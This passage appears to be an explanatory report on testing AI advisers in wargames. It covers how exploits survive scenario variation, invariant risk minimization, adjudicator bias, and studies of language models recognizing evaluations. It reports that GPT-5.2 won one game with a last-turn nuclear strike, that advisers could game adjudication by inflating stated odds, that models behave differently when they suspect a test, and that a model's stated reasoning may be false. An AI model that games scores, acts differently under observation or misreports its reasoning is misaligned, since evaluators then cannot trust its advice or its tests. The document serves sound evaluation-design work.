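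However, an adviser that gives the same advice whether or not Japan allows the use of its bases has missed something important. Before the runs, the tester should decide which changes ought to affect the advice. A new objective, a real ultimatum or a missing ally should affect it, but the order of the options, the names of the countries and the game's last turn should not. By this standard, GPT-5.2 would be right to respond to an enemy's ultimatum but wrong to start a nuclear war because the game was about to end.

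## What every variant still shares

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 won a contest over mining rights with a nuclear strike on the last turn. Moving the mines and renaming the countries would not have made that strike less attractive, because the game would still have had a last turn. Each trick in the other cases also relies on one feature of the game and still works when the others change.

| Trick | What it relies on | Changes it survives |
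|---|---|---|
| Sending twelve points against four | A jump in the odds at 3:1 | The map |
| Sending one point to each of twelve towns | Flat odds below the threshold | The threshold |
| Luring the enemy out of position in SMACv2 | An enemy program that chases | Units and starting positions |
| Leaving a captured city to fight elsewhere in Atlatl | The rule on who controls a city | The board and the armies |
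| Running right in CoinRun | A coin at the end of the level | The rest of the level |
| Striking on the last turn | A known end | The subject of the crisis |

### When an exploit pays

Suppose an exploit adds *d*(*v*) points to a plan's score in variant *v*, and using it costs *c* points, for example because it ties up troops. The gain *d*(*v*) is negative in variants where the exploit backfires. An adviser who has to choose before learning the variant gains from the exploit if

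E[*d*(*v*)] > *c*,

where E is again the average over the variants. Variation therefore discourages an exploit only if its mean gain is no greater than its cost.

This shows how many variants have to punish the exploit. If it gains *g* points where it works and loses *l* points where it fails, it has to fail in at least a share

(*g* − *c*)/(*g* + *l*)

of the variants. A free trick that gains 20 points where it works and loses 60 where it fails has to fail in a quarter of them. But if the trick does no harm where it fails, as was nearly true of the two extra crew members on Eurisko's ships, the formula gives 100%.

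If *d*(*v*) is greater than *c* in every variant, its mean is also greater than *c*, so the exploit is still worth using however the tester changes the variants' probabilities. Scoring each plan by its worst variant doesn't help either, because the exploit improves the result there too.

An exploit can also survive because the adviser knows which variant it is in. It then uses the exploit only where it pays, which is worth

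E[max(*d*(*v*) − *c*, 0)].

This is positive if the exploit gains points in even one variant that the tester might draw. Suppose a free trick gains 20 points in half the variants and loses 20 in the other half. An adviser that can't tell the variants apart gains nothing from it on average, but one that has read the rules gains an average of 10 points. An adviser that has to infer the variant, and is right 90% of the time, still gains 8. If it can recognize held-out variants equally well, it will do just as well on those, so the held-out gap may be close to zero even though the adviser exploits every game it plays.

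### Learning from the differences between variants

The effect of an artefact often changes from one variant to the next, while the effect of a real cause should stay the same. Averaging over variants ignores this difference. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a training method on it in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They wanted an alternative to training for the worst case, which they had found amounts, under some technical conditions, to training on a weighted average of the cases.

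Their example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the program learns to look at the ground and fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both sets, but its strength varies, which suggests that grass isn't what makes an animal a cow.

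The method looks for a way of summarizing the input, Φ, and a prediction rule, *w*, that is the best possible rule for that summary in every training environment at once. If *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*, it minimizes

Σ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* has to minimize *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) in each *e* separately.

A summary that includes the grass breaks this condition, because the best weight to put on grass differs between the two sets.

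Arjovsky and colleagues also designed an experiment with handwritten digits. A program has to predict each digit's label, which matches the digit's shape 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and its colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training favours a program that follows colour, because it is right about 85% of the time in training, but that program is right only 10% of the time in the test. A program that follows shape can be right 75% of the time in both training environments and the test.

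The method provably works if the relationships are linear, the noise is independent of the real causes and the training environments are diverse enough. Two random halves of one dataset aren't diverse, because both follow the same distribution. Rerunning a wargame with new dice rolls likewise doesn't create a new environment.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many training environments invariant risk minimization needs to find the stable features, whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment. Their model also includes environmental features, whose relationship with the outcome changes between environments. All the features are drawn from normal distributions, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment and knows which environment each example came from. In the linear case, the method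 finds the stable features if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its best solution relies on environmental features.

Suppose an adviser predicts whether an attack will succeed from two irrelevant clues, the length of the scenario text and the number of counters in the box. In one variant, the first clue is 3 units higher before a success than before a failure, and the second is 1 unit higher. In another, the differences are 1 and 3. Each clue is more informative in one variant than in the other, but their sum is 4 units higher before a success in both, so it looks like a stable cause. A third variant in which each clue is only 1 unit higher shows that the sum is not stable either, because it is then only 2 units higher.

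By this count, 24 variants could rule out at most 23 such features, and only if the variants changed them in sufficiently different ways. The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost perfectly imitates the right one in training but reverts to using environmental features in any environment far enough from the training ones. If the correlation between those features and the correct answer is reversed there, the predictor is nearly always wrong. To prevent this, the training environments have to cover roughly the whole range of possible environments, and ordinary averaging would then work about as well.

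Arjovsky and colleagues were more optimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Both papers are about prediction, whereas a wargame adviser must choose actions against an opponent who reacts, so the exact counts don't apply to wargames. But the proofs give no reason to hope that a better training method could make up for missing variants.

No method that learns from game scores alone can determine whether a feature shared by every variant matters in real war. If Blue always fires first, the best weight to put on firing first is the same in every variant, so this advantage passes the test for invariance just as a real cause would. The scores would be the same whether firing first wins real wars or only wins the game, so the method would give the same advice in both cases and be wrong in one. Adding more variants in which Blue fires first wouldn't help. The tester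 has to change who fires first or use evidence from outside the game.

### The regularities that remain

| Shared regularity | What an adviser can exploit | What the tester could change |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating turns and a known end | Acting first, gambling on the last turn | Simultaneous orders, an uncertain end |
| Numerical victory conditions | Anything the scale overvalues | Several scales with different weights |
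| A closed list of actions | Not having to think of options | Free moves, with an umpire |
| One opponent | That opponent's habits | Opponents held back for testing |
| One adjudicator | The adjudicator's preferences | A rotation of adjudicators |
| One design team's beliefs | Whatever the team got wrong | A game by other designers |
| The recognizable fact of being in an exercise | The freedom to advise for the game instead of the war | Requests that look like ordinary staff work |

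A designer can rewrite the turn order, the scoring or the list of actions alone, but changing the opponent, the adjudicator or the design team requires finding other people or programs. Players' recognition that they are in a game is the hardest to remove, because every variant is still a game.

Some features shared by every variant influence the advice without offering a particular trick to exploit. League and Dawson note in War on the Rocks that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action, which is contrary to reality. Abstraction may have a similar effect. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) recounts Emery's 2021 proposal that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to escalation more often because they hide the ethical consequences of war. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, changing the map won't help while deaths still appear only as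 numbers on a screen.

### What an adjudicator adds to every game

Free moves need an adjudicator, who brings the same habits to every scenario. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, regards the adjudicator as the dominant player rather than an impartial controller, because whoever decides the results of moves controls the reality that everyone else sees. In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein (2026) measured how much depends on how this role works.

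Epstein used 378 actions from nine scripted games about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For each action, the player states its chance of success and lists arguments for and against. The adjudicator turns these into a target number and a modifier, and a 20-sided die roll determines the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator, which was either a rulebook, a language model that could adjust the rulebook's result, a language model that set its own target, or a panel of four models.

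When the same model ruled on the same actions twice, 3 to 6% of the outcomes changed if it started from the rulebook and 14 to 16% if it ruled freely. Switching between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than repeating the same model did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but most of these changes cancelled out in the total number of successes, which rose only from 271 to 279.

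An adviser can't exploit random changes like these, but it can exploit a rule that stays the same in every variant. The clearest example in Epstein's experiment is the rule that sets the target number from the player's own estimate of the odds. A stated chance of 60% gives a target of 9, and 90% gives a target of 3. If the arguments add 2 to the roll, claiming 90% instead of 60% raises the real chance of success from 70% to 95%. The scripted players didn't try this, but an adviser scored by these rules would have good reason to claim high odds in every scenario.

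Rulings depended much less on the stated odds when models ruled freely. The correlation between the stated odds and the target was −1 for the rulebook, between −0.60 and −0.93 for models that adjusted the rulebook's result, and between −0.14 and −0.41 for models that ruled freely. It was close to zero for the panel. Free adjudication therefore seems to weaken this loophole, but it makes the rulings less repeatable.

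Using a language model as the umpire may also introduce biases. Earlier research that Epstein cites found that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing, so an adviser built on the same model as the umpire could have an unearned advantage in every variant. Epstein's experiment can't show which adjudicator was most accurate, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human experts ruled on the same actions.

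### Recognizing an exercise

A language model that recognizes a wargame may recommend whatever wins the game, even if it would advise a real government differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well twelve models could tell evaluations from ordinary use, based on 746 transcripts of both kinds. The models' scores correspond to picking the evaluation from a pair of transcripts, one of each kind, 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than that developer's older ones. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

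*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer difference at OpenAI. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts of its own work, it labelled as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test and 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Neither study tested wargames, but a prompt with a turn counter, two countries called Red and Blue and a numbered list of actions is probably just as easy to recognize.

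Models don't always act on a suspicion that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, examined the written reasoning of models given hazardous tasks. The models suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but carried out the instruction anyway.

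A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of each of the six models they examined.

Recognition is hard to correct for because it can bias the result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from its belief that somebody is testing its values. The first may make the model behave worse than it would in reality, because it expects no consequences, and the second may make it behave better. In a crisis game, the first belief could lead a model to recommend a nuclear strike and the second to recommend talks, and the tester usually can't tell which belief it holds.

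### Remedies and what they cost

Hiding the drawn rules is the easiest remedy when a computer runs the game. It is harder with human players, who usually need the rules to play, so an umpire has to calculate the results for them. An adviser can also work out hidden rules during a long game. The tester can prevent this by redrawing the rules often and clearing the adviser's memory, but then the exercise no longer tests whether the adviser learns from experience, as a good commander should.

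Changing the structure of the game can remove regularities that changing its numbers can't. The tester could have both sides submit orders at the same time, or draw the scoring scale after both sides have chosen their plans. Every new rule has to work with all the others, so designers need time to find broken combinations. Filters that reject broken games can also leave the remaining games with new features in common, as happened with the generated card games.

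A second design team can expose the first team's mistakes, but not those that both teams share. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every designer has been taught a certain false belief, and that otherwise each team independently has a 20% chance of making the same mistake. One team then gets it wrong 28% of the time, two teams both get it wrong about 14% of the time, and five teams all get it wrong just over 10% of the time. A second game costs as much as the first and roughly halves the risk that every game contains the mistake, but three more games lower that risk by less than four percentage points in total.

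Free adjudication lets an adviser propose anything but introduces the noise that Epstein measured. Rotating the adjudicators stops an adviser from tuning its plans to one adjudicator's habits, and a panel reduces the influence of any one member but needs several times as many rulings. Disagreement within the panel was a poor predictor of whether its ruling would depart from the rulebook's outcome, which happened in 9% of cases when the members nearly agreed and 10.5% when they were far apart.

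Epstein therefore recommends counting how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One conclusion of the original exercise was that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. It depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time a model made the rulings again. Another conclusion depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one of nine games, in one of the repeats. A ministry should likewise be wary of a plan that wins only because of a single generous ruling.

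A tester can make a test harder to recognize by building it from real requests. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. GPT-5.2 judged these to be tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real conversations. A defence ministry could insert test questions into its routine planning work, but it would have to give the adviser confidential papers, and it has few real requests for advice on a nuclear crisis. Williams and colleagues' forecasts could also be badly wrong. They predicted that one kind of misbehaviour would be 21 times rarer than it turned out to be.

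The tester can also ask why the advice should work outside the game. "The defender has no reserve within a day's march" might be a reason to send twelve battalions, but "twelve points reach the 3:1 column" is not. Experts have to judge these answers, which takes time, and the experts may share the designers' mistakes. A language model can also give a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with its choice, and League and Dawson warn that the reasoning models report can be false.

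A stated reason is more useful if the tester can check it. If the adviser says its plan works because the enemy has no reserve nearby, the tester can add a reserve and replay the plan. If the plan does just as well, the adviser was wrong about why it worked, and the tester should look for an artefact. This takes extra runs for every reason the adviser gives, and the result is evidence only about the game.

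### Three objections to varying the game

Most of the noise that variation adds disappears if the tester plays every plan in the same variants, as with the tanks in a procurement wargame. This matters because critics can object to adding noise to games that, as League and Dawson complain, already have too few runs. Suppose the variants differ in difficulty by a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck within a run adds another 10. If two plans each play 25 different variants, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If both play the same 25, it falls to 2.8, the same as if each plan played one fixed scenario 25 times.

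This calculation assumes that neither plan suits some variants better than others. If one does, the standard error will be larger, but the tester will also learn where each plan works. Human players are a bigger difficulty because they remember a variant after playing it once. Testing the second plan therefore requires new players, and differences in ability between the groups add noise.

A second objection is that results are no longer comparable if the game keeps changing. A ministry that wants to know whether this year's adviser is better than last year's can keep a fixed set of variants and add new ones each year. Shadarevian and colleagues could add later models to their card-game ranking because those models played the same fifty games against some of the same opponents. But the fixed set will gradually leak, and developers will tune their advisers to it. If an adviser's lead over an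 untuned plan is much larger on the old variants than on the new ones, this has probably happened.

The most serious objection is that variation can penalize sound advice that depends on a true detail. Suppose heavy seas prevent landings on an island for ten months of the year. A tester who draws the weather at random, whatever the month, teaches the adviser to ignore the calendar. The theory of invariance has the same drawback. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the best invariant predictor is designed to ignore information that is useful but unstable. In the test with coloured digits, relying on shape lowers accuracy in the training environments by 5 to 15 percentage points, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who knows that the colours will stay reliable.

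The tester should therefore keep well-established facts fixed, or vary them and tell the adviser. If the adviser is told that the seas are calm in a different month, its plan should move the landing to that month. This works well for seas and distances, but a tester who mistakes the 3:1 rule for a fact will build it into every variant.
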